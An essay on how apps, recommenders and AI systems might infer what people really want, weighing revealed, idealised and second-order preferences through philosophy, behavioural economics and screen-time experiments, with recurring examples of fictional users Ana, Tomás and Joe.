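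Edelman and colleagues make a similar complaint and add that such corrections can remove distorted preferences but do little else. This is true of Brandt's test when he uses it to weed out desires, but full information can also give people new desires. Choosing the conditions is a value judgement either way, though some choices are much easier to accept than others, and hardly anyone would object to learning which box contains the diamond.

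### Keeping the extrapolation short

Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation goes by how hard it would be to explain to the person. At a short distance, she would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. Telling Fred about box B is a short step, while leaving his decision to kill Steve out of his volition is a medium one.

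Yudkowsky thinks that a helpful person shouldn't go further than a friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to his imagined superintelligence, which he expects to predict people far better. But his reason for the rule covers any system that predicts people unreliably, including one that has only Ana's clicks and messages to go on.

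An assistant can also check a short correction with the person. Suppose Ana asks an assistant to do her exercises because she thinks they count towards her grade. If they don't, the assistant can tell her so and see whether she still wants the answers. It doesn't have to guess what she would say after a year of reflection, and she can correct it if it has misunderstood her.

Yudkowsky suggests relying on longer extrapolations more for warnings than for instructions. If our very distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason not to let anyone destroy it all, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it now. Similarly, a prediction that Ana would regret deleting three years of Portuguese notes is a good reason to ask her to confirm, but a prediction that she would one day love pottery is a poor reason to fill her feed with it.

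The modest version is safer but solves fewer problems. It would help if Ana had a fact wrong, but she already knows how long she watches clips and how she feels the next day. She may simply want both the clips and the course. Tomás might learn that his friends admire dancers and still say that a man shouldn't dance.

Taylor would expect the facts to leave the answer open in this way. In a full-information theory, reflection uncovers an answer that a person's psychology and the facts have already settled, but Taylor thinks reflection partly shapes the answer, because people's values change as they put them into words. If he is right, Ana doesn't yet have a finished view of her evenings that an advisor could discover. An AI might correctly predict that after a month of thinking she would call her evenings a waste and give up the clips. But she would come to hold that view by doing the thinking,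 which she hasn't done yet.

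## The view that no truer preference lies behind choices

If Ana has no fully formed view of her evenings for an advisor to discover, an app may have nothing better to go by than her choices. Economists have long relied on such revealed preferences without asking what lies behind them.

### The case for stopping at choices

People can say they want anything, but when they choose, they usually have to give something up. Edelman, who wants to replace revealed preferences, still credits them with showing people's "battle-tested priorities". At breakfast Ana can say she values the course, her sleep, her friends and her sister. In the evening she has three free hours, and whatever she does with them takes time from something else on that list. Her choice also reflects her moods and scruples at that moment, without a designer having to know what they are.

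Judging what people want by their choices is also fairer to those who don't explain themselves well, such as the man who visits his wife in a care home. How he spends his afternoons would be a better guide to what matters to him than anything he says about them.

The best argument for this view is that a designer who overrules Tuesday's viewing in favour of Sunday's limit, or of what Ana would want after a month of thinking, must decide which moments in her life count. In practice, a designer who follows her choices must decide this too, because she also chose to set the limit and to sign up for the course.

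### What a choice leaves open

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938. It requires only that people's choices be consistent. If Ana picks the clip when she could have had the lesson, she must not pick the lesson another time when she could have had the clip. As long as she follows this rule, an economist can use some of her choices to predict others without knowing how she feels about any of them.

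Samuelson didn't claim that people are better off when they get what they choose. In a passage that Edelman quotes, he warned that nothing in his paper "touches upon at any point the problem of welfare economics", except by showing that economists had confused the two subjects. His paper therefore doesn't support a company that cites Ana's hour of viewing as proof that the clips are good for her.

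The economist Amartya Sen raised a further problem, which arises even when people choose calmly and make no mistakes. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he tells of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, then complains when the second takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, because that is the one he got.

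A boy who takes the small apple may prefer small apples, or he may want the large one and think it rude to take it. An economist could try to find out which by leaving the boy alone with the fruit. If the boy then took the large apple, the economist could say that his real options had been "the large apple, rudely" and "the small apple, politely". That seems right, but describing the options this way requires knowing about the boy's manners, which the choice alone doesn't show. Similarly, if Ana watches every clip her sister sends, she may love the clips or love her sister, and only in the first case would she want similar clips from strangers.

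### Preferences that people make when asked

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others argue that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, instead of recalling one they already have. In the early 1970s Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein compared two ways of asking about bets. When people chose between a likely small win and an unlikely large one, they often picked the likely win. When they priced each bet separately, many of those who picked the likely win put a higher price on the other bet.

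*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a simpler case, an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler with students who were randomly assigned to groups. One group said whether they would rather have a coffee mug or each of several sums of money. Another group received mugs first and said whether they would sell them for each of the same sums. Everyone would go home with either a mug or some money, so the two groups faced the same outcomes. But the median value of a mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers, probably because giving up a mug feels worse than failing to get one.

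Suppose, for simplicity, that both values came from one student, and that each combines what the mug is really worth to her with an effect of the context:

3.12 = true value + effect of choosing

7.12 = true value + effect of selling

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the two effects differ by $4.00, but it doesn't give the true value. If the true value is $3.12, selling inflated it; if it is $7.12, choosing deflated it; and if it is $5, both contexts distorted it. Repeating the experiment with more mugs wouldn't help, because each new answer would also come from some context.

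Another experiment that Infante and colleagues describe is closer to Ana's problem. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen let workers pick a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, even when the delivery time was the same. Being hungry now is a poor reason to want a Mars bar in a week, but the result doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the better choice.

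These results are strong evidence against exact preferences that stay the same in every context, but weaker evidence against preferences in general. A student whose price for a mug can move between $3 and $7 may still reliably prefer the mug to 50 cents, and $20 to the mug. People seem to construct the exact figure within limits they already have.

### The rational agent inside the person

Many behavioural economists accept these findings but still want to give people what they prefer. They try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. The American philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*. Purified preferences resemble the idealised preferences of philosophers, but advocates of purification usually say that the person already has them and that her errors hide them.

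Infante and colleagues think this picture assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who use it offer psychological explanations for departures from rational choice, but not for the rational choices underneath. They also don't say what correct reasoning is, or why it should always produce a complete ranking of a person's options.

To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, an ordinary man choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria, who tends to take whichever is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. If these facts don't settle which is better, he may still feel drawn to the more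 prominent one, and he makes no error of reasoning if he takes it. Purifying Joe's preferences would then not remove the effect of the display.

A defender might reply that psychologists have already found the inner agent. Many of them distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, and the reflective kind could be the source of Joe's true preferences. Infante and colleagues answer that automatic thinking evolved first. Reflection probably developed to help with problems that automatic thinking couldn't solve, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

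Even someone determined to be consistent may have several ways of doing it. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed that his own preferences broke the rules of rational choice he had helped to establish. The problem involved four gambles, which he rewrote as lotteries with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
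| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2.5 million | Nothing |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4, so he thought those tickets should make no difference. Without them, the two choices are identical, so he had to give up one of his preferences to be consistent. He asked himself whether he would trade a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million, found that he wouldn't, and switched to Gamble 3. He said he had corrected an error. As Infante and colleagues point out, he could have become just as consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching to Gamble 2.

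This criticism seriously weakens the idea that purification always recovers a preference the person already had, but it doesn't show that purification never does. Infante and colleagues accept that when several companies sell the same electricity, customers truly prefer to pay less, even if a confusing tariff leads them to pay more. They add that prices give an objective ranking, which the choice between cake and fruit lacks. Some of Ana's choices are like the choice of tariff. If she pays for a course she could get free from her library, we can see that she has made a mistake without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her.

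### Joe in the cafeteria

Hausman later argued that Joe truly prefers the fruit. He supposes that Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, so health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do. Hausman denies that this conclusion requires an inner agent, because it relies only on what the real Joe would say about his own life.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), adds some facts about Joe. He has always said that small pleasures also matter to him. He admires people who keep their resolutions, but thinks life should have room for spontaneity. At the counter, hungry and looking at the cake, he decides to be spontaneous today. Later, he looks at his waistline in a mirror and regrets his decision. Infante and colleagues see no reason to treat the man at the mirror as the real Joe. Asking Joe which of the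 two is more truly himself won't help, because his answer could also depend on whether he is at the counter or the mirror.

They add that if Joe had not brought enough money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. This symmetry could weaken if his regret about fruit always disappeared by the end of lunch, while his regret about cake came back every week for years. That would be some reason to trust the regret about cake, but not a decisive one, since people can also spend years regretting things that were good for them.

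Defenders of purification can also do without an inner agent by looking for the preference that best fits Joe's other attitudes. If he intends to stay healthy and believes this requires eating fruit today, he contradicts himself by choosing cake. But he probably doesn't believe that, since one slice won't make him ill. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) also defends preference-based theories against the inner-agent objection. The defence is plausible for theories that look for coherence, but it doesn't guarantee that only one set of preferences will be coherent.

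In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the philosopher C. Tyler DesRoches adds a third step to the argument by considering all of Joe's lunches together. He supposes that Joe has a *value commitment* to his health, meaning that Joe cares about it, thinks he has good reasons to, and would still approve of caring about it if he reflected. This commitment leads Joe to adopt a plan for eating. Choices that fit the plan express what DesRoches calls his *values-based preferences*.

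DesRoches imagines Joe choosing lunch on 100 days. Each time Joe reaches the counter, he wants cake today and fruit on the other 99 days. If he follows this preference every time, he will eat 100 slices of cake. Yet even at the counter, he would rather have 100 pieces of fruit than 100 slices of cake. Choosing one lunch at a time therefore gives him a result he never wants, so a plan serves him better by his own standards.

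The plan may allow some cake, since 99 healthy lunches and one slice still make a healthy diet. Joe may also depart from it when a craving exceeds what the philosopher David Gauthier calls the *threshold of immediacy*. At the counter, he asks himself whether he would be willing to give in to every craving at least this strong. Suppose he has cravings of strength 6 or more at 60 of the 100 lunches, and cravings of strength 9 or more at only three. He would not be willing to eat cake at 60 lunches, so he should resist a 6, but he might gladly eat it at three and so give in to a 9. The same test would let Ana keep her study plan and still watch clips after a terrible day.

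Hausman's step is the weakest of the three because health can matter more to Joe than sweets without mattering more at every lunch. Infante and colleagues need only show that the facts about Joe permit both choices, and they do. DesRoches improves on Hausman because Joe's plan can rule out 60 slices without making any particular slice a mistake.

However, DesRoches reaches this result partly by assuming that Joe has settled on health. If Joe is equally committed to spontaneity, he might plan for five slices when he is at the mirror and 30 when he is at the counter. His plans would then conflict over the budget instead of today's lunch. DesRoches also recommends *resolute choice*, which means sticking to a plan without outside help. If Joe trusted himself less, he would drink a litre of water before lunch to control his cravings, but DesRoches thinks it is better to skip the water and keep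 the plan. That is better for people who can do it, but Ana couldn't, so she set a limit on her app.

### Are values steadier than choices?

DesRoches's answer also depends on people's values staying more stable than their choices. He says they do, because people endorse their values on reflection, but he gives no data. The claim is partly true by definition. If Joe cared about his health only in January, DesRoches wouldn't count this as a value commitment.

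A researcher could test the claim by asking the same people each month what matters to them while recording what they eat. A simple comparison would make values look more stable than choices, because "my health matters to me" is vague enough to stay true even if someone's diet changes completely. It would be fairer to ask a question as specific as a choice, such as how many desserts a month Joe would accept for the sake of his health, sometimes before lunch and sometimes after.

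There is some reason to expect those answers to change. Infante and colleagues cite research by David Schkade and Kahneman, which found that when people judge their satisfaction with their lives, the weight they give to each part of life can depend on what they are thinking about. One might have expected a judgement about life as a whole to be steadier than a choice of snack. The finding is a reason to measure how stable each person's values are before a system relies on them, though it doesn't show that values change as often as choices of food do.

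### Valuing the opportunity to choose

Robert Sugden, one of the economists behind the inner-agent critique, proposes to stop looking for true preferences. Under his *opportunity criterion*, it is good for people to have more options, whether or not their preferences are consistent. Collins's review of Sugden's book, *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, describes this as an attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one. A utilitarian planner tries to increase people's welfare, whereas a contractarian looks for arrangements that people could agree to for their own reasons.

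For Joe, the criterion favors a cafeteria that sells both cake and fruit at fair prices, but it doesn't settle which he should eat. Joe may know that the display affects him and still want the cafeteria to respect whatever he chooses. For Ana, the criterion favors an app that keeps both clips and lessons within easy reach. This avoids much of the guesswork about what she really wants and protects her from wrong guesses.

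But a feed also has to show something first. If the app holds a million clips and ten thousand lessons, Ana has the opportunity to watch any of them whether the clips or the lessons come first, so the criterion doesn't determine which order is better. It also doesn't settle whether the app should offer her a limit. Offering one gives her an extra option on Sunday, but the limit removes an option on Tuesday. To decide which option matters more, the designer has to compare Ana's interests on the two days, which the criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

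The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020) finds the critique of purification powerful but thinks it doesn't sufficiently support Sugden's more radical proposal. That seems right. If purification sometimes fails, economists can use it more cautiously without giving up on people's preferences when it works. *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2025) takes a middle course. It calls for theorists to state openly which values they rely on when they interpret choices, and proposes a weaker principle of respect for consumers that leaves room to correct their errors.

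### Several models of the same person

People who discuss how to align AI with human wishes have raised a similar doubt. An AI that tries to learn what Tomás wants has to build a model of him. In one model, he wants to dance and is afraid of his father. In another, he wants to be a restrained man and gives in to temptation at night. A third describes two competing drives, neither of which is Tomás. All three predict that he will watch dance videos after midnight and block them in the morning, but they have different implications for whether an assistant would help him by removing the block or by strengthening it.

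On this view, people want things in the sense that describing them as wanting things is useful. For example, someone who knows that a chess champion wants to win can predict that she will beat a beginner, even without being able to predict any of her moves. But several such descriptions may work equally well, and there may be nothing inside the person that makes one of them the correct one. A formal result about inferring preferences from behaviour supports part of this view.

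More evidence will break some of these ties. If Tomás moved to another city, stopped speaking to his father and removed the block within a week, the first model would look better than the second. He could also tell the assistant that he was tired of being afraid. Others may remain however much anyone learns, especially if Tomás describes himself differently on different days and each description affects what he does next.

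The doubt can't extend to whether people want things at all. Someone who says it would be bad for an AI to act on the wrong model presumably means that people wouldn't want it to. The objection therefore relies on some ordinary wants that the speaker feels able to identify. It works better as a warning against treating the most convenient model as the only one.

### Where the answer is fixed and where it isn't

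Joe may have no true preference between cake and fruit on a particular Tuesday and still have a true preference for seeing his grandchildren grow up. A blog post from the London School of Economics explains how both can be the case. People's basic desires, such as those for health or tasty food, are often vague, and there may be several acceptable ways of trading one off against another. A person who chooses differently on different days may be making that trade-off in different ways. *Reply to Hausman* (Thoma, 2024) similarly argues that choices often come from attitudes to particular aspects of the options, not from an overall ranking. Joe really does want to be healthy and really does like cake, even if these attitudes don't determine which lunch he prefers overall.

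Infante and colleagues describe a cautious rule suggested by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. If a person picks one option over another whatever the irrelevant details of the situation, the rule counts that as her preference. If her choice changes with those details, the rule leaves the matter open. Infante and colleagues call the rule "rather unhelpful" because it leaves so much open, but it is useful for an app designer to know which questions are open.

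The same idea can extend to the weights on Ana's desires, where the course beat the clips if its weight was above 1.6. Nobody could name the exact weight, but suppose that everything Ana says and does fits a range of weights equally well:

| Weights that fit the evidence | What Ana wants more tonight |
|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | Clips |
| 1.2 to 2.5 | No settled answer |
| 2 to 3 | The course |

A critic can rightly point out that Ana has no exact weight in any of the three rows, but this undermines the answer only in the middle one. In the first and last rows, the answer doesn't depend on the weight.

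So indeterminacy in some cases rules out the idea that every choice already has a right answer within the person, but it leaves open that people have a real will in other cases. The experiments with mugs and snacks can't show how many of Ana's evenings belong in the middle row, because that depends on Ana. An evening can also move out of that row. If she decides to spend three evenings a week on Portuguese and finds after a month that she is glad of it, the app can then get those evenings right or wrong, which it couldn't before.

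## Whether a recommender can act on second-order preferences

Suppose Ana is glad to have three study evenings a week and wants her desire to study to determine what she does on them, but she still spends some of them watching clips. To serve that second-order preference, the app has to detect it, and nearly all its data about Ana is a record of what she has watched.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

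A longer record would eliminate some of Brown's six explanations for a twelve-second pause, but others would fit a record of any length. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer tries to divide this behaviour into the person's goals and her *planner*, the way she turns goals into actions, including her habits and mistakes. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any goals, because there is always some planner that would produce that behaviour from those goals.

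In the table below, a positive number means that Ana wants something and a negative number means that she wants to avoid it.

| Account of Ana | Clip | Lesson | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes clips, chooses well | 1 | −1 | Takes the higher number | Watches the clip |
| Dislikes clips, chooses compulsively | −1 | 1 | Takes the lower number | Watches the clip |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit | Watches the clip |

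An app that acts on the first row will show her more clips, and one that acts on the second will hide them. Another year of data on her behavior can't settle which row is right, because all three predict the same behavior for that year.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Surprisingly, the paper shows that this doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A programmer can turn the first row's program into the second's just by reversing the signs of the goals and the rule for choosing, so the two programs are about equally long. Accounts like the third row are among the simplest.

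Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that a believable account is probably much longer, because it has to describe a person's errors in detail. For instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The Ana in the second row is a strange person. If she always took the option she liked least, she would also eat food she hated and miss every train she wanted to catch. A friend would say that Ana chooses sensibly most of the time and badly when she is tired and holding her phone. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people can reach such judgements because they share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They don't get these assumptions from observing behaviour. According to *The dangers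 in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), an observer could work out Ana's preferences from her behaviour if they also knew exactly how irrational she was.

An app can therefore learn what Ana wants only if its designer assumes something about when to trust her choices. Even if Tomás removed his block after moving away from his father, the designer could conclude that he had been afraid only by assuming that people act more freely when nobody is watching them. This assumption is sensible, and the designer should state it openly because no amount of viewing data could have produced it.

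### Two systems and a bowl of crisps

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, adopt one such assumption and work out its consequences. They begin with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had contained salad, the host could safely have refilled it.

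In their model, each user has an impulsive *system 1* and a forward-looking *system 2*, and they treat system 2's preferences as the user's own. If a clip appeals to Ana's system 1, she goes on to the next clip without deciding to. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to leave. The company in the model wants only to make its users better off, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour, not from advertising.

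Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of a clip to system 2 while it still wants to watch.
- W is the value of whatever else Ana could do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each clip, that system 2 wants another.
- p is the chance that a clip grabs system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its *moreishness*.

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) clips on average and gains v − W from each one. System 1 then keeps Ana watching for another p/(1 − p) clips. She gets nothing from these and loses W each time, which gives:

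Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value to Ana = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and the company tries two changes to its feed. One fills the feed with clips that system 2 wants more of, and the other with clips that are harder to stop watching.

| Feed | q | p | Clips she wants | Extra clips | Session length | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
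| More satisfying | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 4/5 | 4/5 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the session from five clips to nine, and the company sees only the length. One change nearly doubles the session's value to Ana, while the other cuts it by four fifths. If the company makes the feed so gripping that she would watch more than five extra clips, a visit has negative value to her and she deletes the app. The company's figures would rise steadily until then.

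In this model, a clip that grabs system 1 may also be more enjoyable for system 2, in which case a moderately moreish feed can be best for the user. Longer sessions can be worth less to the user even when impulse plays no part, since a company can show a series of long instructional videos where a single short one would do. But if no clip is very moreish and all clips are worth about the same, engagement is a fairly good guide to what helps the user.

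The model can also be used to predict the effect of reminders to take a break. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder, which has no value in itself, never triggers system 1 and never satisfies system 2's wish for a clip. If we average the quantities over the whole feed, as Kleinberg and colleagues do for mixtures of content, the reminders raise the value of the moreish feed from 1 to about 1.9 and lower that of the satisfying feed from 9 to 8. They would help the version of Ana with the moreish feed and slightly annoy the version with the satisfying feed, even though both had equally long sessions.

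All of this assumes that system 2 is the real Ana, an assumption Infante and colleagues refused to make about Joe and his cake. A designer who shares their doubts can keep the equations and read "value to Ana" as "value by the standards Ana applies on Sunday". System 2's preferences also aren't second-order in Frankfurt's sense. They concern how many clips to watch, and someone could want to stop after five without having any view about her own cravings.

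### What people do when they can set limits

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) let people make the kind of choice Ana makes on Sundays. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads, and analysed the 1,933 who completed the study. Everyone installed an app that recorded screen time. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set a daily limit for each app on their phone, and changes to a limit took effect the next day. After reaching a limit, some participants could extend it immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it.

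Without being paid to, 89 percent of the people with access to limits set ones tight enough to restrict their usual use at some point, and 78 percent still had such limits more than three weeks after the last survey. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Over 12 weeks, people with access to limits used these for 22 fewer minutes a day than people without it, a 16 percent reduction. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

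These figures are good evidence that many people want less of what they keep choosing. They are stronger evidence than survey answers alone, because participants put up with apps that stopped working in the middle of the evening, and most of them kept the limits. However, Allcott and colleagues had asked participants in the surveys for their ideal screen time and encouraged them to set limits to match, and they expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

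The limits would also have removed 53 minutes a day across all apps if people had kept to them and otherwise used their phones as before. The actual reduction was smaller, mainly because people extended their limits, and the record doesn't show why. Ana might extend hers because she can't put the phone down or because her sister has just sent her something. A forced delay helps separate these cases, because a craving may fade within 20 minutes and a good reason usually won't.

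In a second part of the experiment, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than other participants, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes less. So what people watch now affects how much they want to watch later. This makes inference harder still, because a feed based on Ana's habits also helps form them.

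The researchers combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. They define a self-control problem as consuming more today than a person would have chosen in advance. This definition is another normative assumption, and the estimate can't justify it. If Ana understands her needs better when she relaxes on Tuesday than when she plans on Sunday, some of those 48 minutes correct a mistake in her plan.

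In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief about the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stress how much people differ. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. In the original survey, 42 percent said they used their phones the right amount. A company that cut everyone's feed by a third would take time away from many people who had no complaint.

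A time limit comes closer to a second-order preference than anything in a viewing history, because Ana chooses in advance which of her desires to act on. But it doesn't reveal her reason, which may only be that she has to be up at six. It also doesn't help the app choose what to show her in the first twenty minutes.

Following people's advance choices didn't clearly make them happier. Both groups reported that their screen time was closer to their ideal, and those who earned money for cutting back found it easier to concentrate. But access to limits raised overall well-being by only 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. This is a weak objection to limits, since a person can have good reasons for wanting less screen time that don't show up in a happiness score after a few weeks.

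### What happens when a feed follows what people say

Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied about 800 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person and the latest tweets from the accounts that person followed, then asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, but not when the tweets were political. Of the political tweets that the algorithm picked, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of those in the chronological feed.

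This is direct evidence that a feed built on engagement can miss what its users say they want, but weaker evidence about second-order preferences. Someone who doesn't want to see an angry tweet may dislike the tweet itself or dislike how eagerly she reads such tweets, and her rating is the same either way. Ana would probably rate the kitchen clip highly while watching it. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by these ratings, the feed contained less anger and hostility but possibly more tweets that people already agreed with, so a feed based on stated preferences can also have faults.

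Khambatta and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Recommendation Algorithms to Ideal Preferences Makes Users Better Off*, more directly studied the difference that troubles Ana. In an experiment with 6,488 participants, they compared a recommender built from people's actual preferences with one built from their ideal preferences. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people who received them felt better off and more often thought they had spent their time well. They were also willing to pay more for the service and said they were more likely to use it again.

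The study shows that a recommender can use people's stated ideals, and that people like the results. "Ideal" here is close to what Frankfurt had in mind, because it invites people to judge what they usually choose. But it is still a stated preference, and the benefits are also self-reported. People may enjoy being recommended something worthy and never get round to it, like the man with no opera tickets. The fall in clicks suggests that this happened to some extent. A worthwhile follow-up would give the same people an ideal feed for three months and then let them choose whether to keep it for a small fee. If they paid, that would be the same kind of evidence that Allcott and colleagues have for limits.

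### Choosing a signal to optimise

The fictional executives in the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues face this choice for a company that guides three billion people's lives around the clock. Randy, the libertarian, would measure engagement and occasionally ask users a question in the moment. He is sure that addicted users will say they would rather be doing something else, but only those like Frankfurt's unwilling addict would say so. If the craving also affects Ana's judgement, Randy's metric will miss what she thinks the next morning.

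His colleague Harald's metric, regret on looking back, leaves out whatever Ana never thought of wanting. Nichola, the company's ethicist, points out that people may have no regrets only because they don't appreciate what could have been. If Ana had never heard of the Portuguese course, she might look back contentedly on a year of clips. A company can also improve its score on this metric by driving people away. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about the time users wish they hadn't spent, which users can bring to zero by never opening the app.

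Nichola proposes learning from other people. She first suggests finding users who resemble Ana but have more experience of life, and recommending what they enjoyed and didn't regret. This helps because Ana can't compare an evening with one she has never had, but somebody else has had it. The method would often give good advice about sleep. But it doesn't account for how Ana differs from these people, and it would be little use to Tomás if the older men most like him had all grown up in the same town and come to agree with his father.

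Her other suggestion is to let each user pick an authority, such as a philosopher or a religion, and measure how well the user's life matches that authority's idea of a good life. Psychological research would add some conditions for everybody, such as avoiding loneliness. Randy objects that this could mean nudging everyone to get married because married people are happier on average. His objection is fair to the psychological conditions, but less so to the authorities, since users choose those themselves. But Ana may admire the Stoics and still disagree with them about how to spend her evenings, and the system would follow the Stoics.

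Each metric doesn't measure something that another does, so optimising any one alone seems unwise. Surveys are better suited to checking a feed than to running it. Companies collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that even a few answers can reveal what kind of feed a company has. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the clips are probably both valuable and moreish. The company could also ask Ana how many clips she had wanted to watch. If she says five but watched nine, the four extra clips put the moreishness of her feed at 4/5.

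Franklin and colleagues report that recommenders that use people's ratings have widely fallen out of favour because they predict behaviour less well. That is a poor reason for companies to neglect ratings unless their goal is to predict behaviour. If Ana rates verb lessons highly and then watches clips, her rating is a bad predictor of how she spends her evening, but it may still accurately describe how she would like to spend it.

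People can express a second-order preference more fully in ordinary language than through any of these signals. Ana could write, "I keep getting pulled into cooking disasters. Show me fewer of them on weeknights and more things in Portuguese." Brown describes proposals for *conversational recommenders*, which would let people adjust a feed this way. He also describes *middleware*, a service that would replace a platform's ranking with one from an outside organisation, such as a group of universities. The instruction about Portuguese is easy to follow, but if Ana asked for clips that are easier to stop watching, the app would first need to measure moreishness.

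A limit and an instruction would cover much of what Ana wants. The limit would determine how long the feed runs, and the instruction would influence what it shows. The recommender could occasionally ask her at the weekend whether she still agrees with both. It could still use her viewing history to choose between Portuguese cooking clips, where she has no reason to distrust her own taste.

### The controls that people have

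Much of this already exists in some form. Apple and Google build screen-time limits into their phones, and most large platforms have their own. In December 2025 Instagram introduced a control called Your Algorithm, which lists the topics its system has inferred a person likes in short videos and lets her ask for more or less of them. Many platforms also have buttons for seeing fewer posts of a certain kind.

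Allcott and colleagues say few people use the limits, compared with 89 percent in their experiment, though they don't give an exact figure. They attribute this partly to companies burying the limits in settings menus. Users can also override most built-in limits immediately. But if a limit can't be relaxed, people who regret setting it may abandon the tool altogether. Allcott and colleagues favour something in between, such as a short wait before the app reopens.

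Brown cites research by Jonathan Stray and others, who found that many users see no value in the feed controls they have. Some of these users are surely content with their feeds, but others may have pressed "see fewer posts like this", noticed no change, and learned not to bother. Users may also not want to manage their feeds every evening, even if they would happily answer one good question about them. The high take-up in the limits experiment suggests that how a company offers a control matters a great deal, though people who volunteer for a study of their screen time are probably keener than most to use one.

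The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a different kind of control. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. That version might show posts in chronological order from accounts a person follows, or whatever is popular in her country. Where users can choose between versions, the act also requires the choice to be easy to reach from the feed.

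For someone with Ana's problem, it matters that the choice lasts. If she has to repeat Sunday's decision every time she opens the app, she will also have to make it on Tuesday night. Bits of Freedom, a digital-rights group, complained that Facebook and Instagram kept going back to the profiled feed. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep a feed without profiling once they had selected it.

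But a feed without profiling doesn't serve her second-order preference. It stops the app from guessing what she wants from her behaviour, but doesn't replace the guess with anything about Portuguese. A list of the most popular clips in the country could easily be as hard to stop watching as the feed it replaced. The rule is more useful to people who object to being profiled or want to see only what their friends post, and it gives researchers something to compare the usual feed with.

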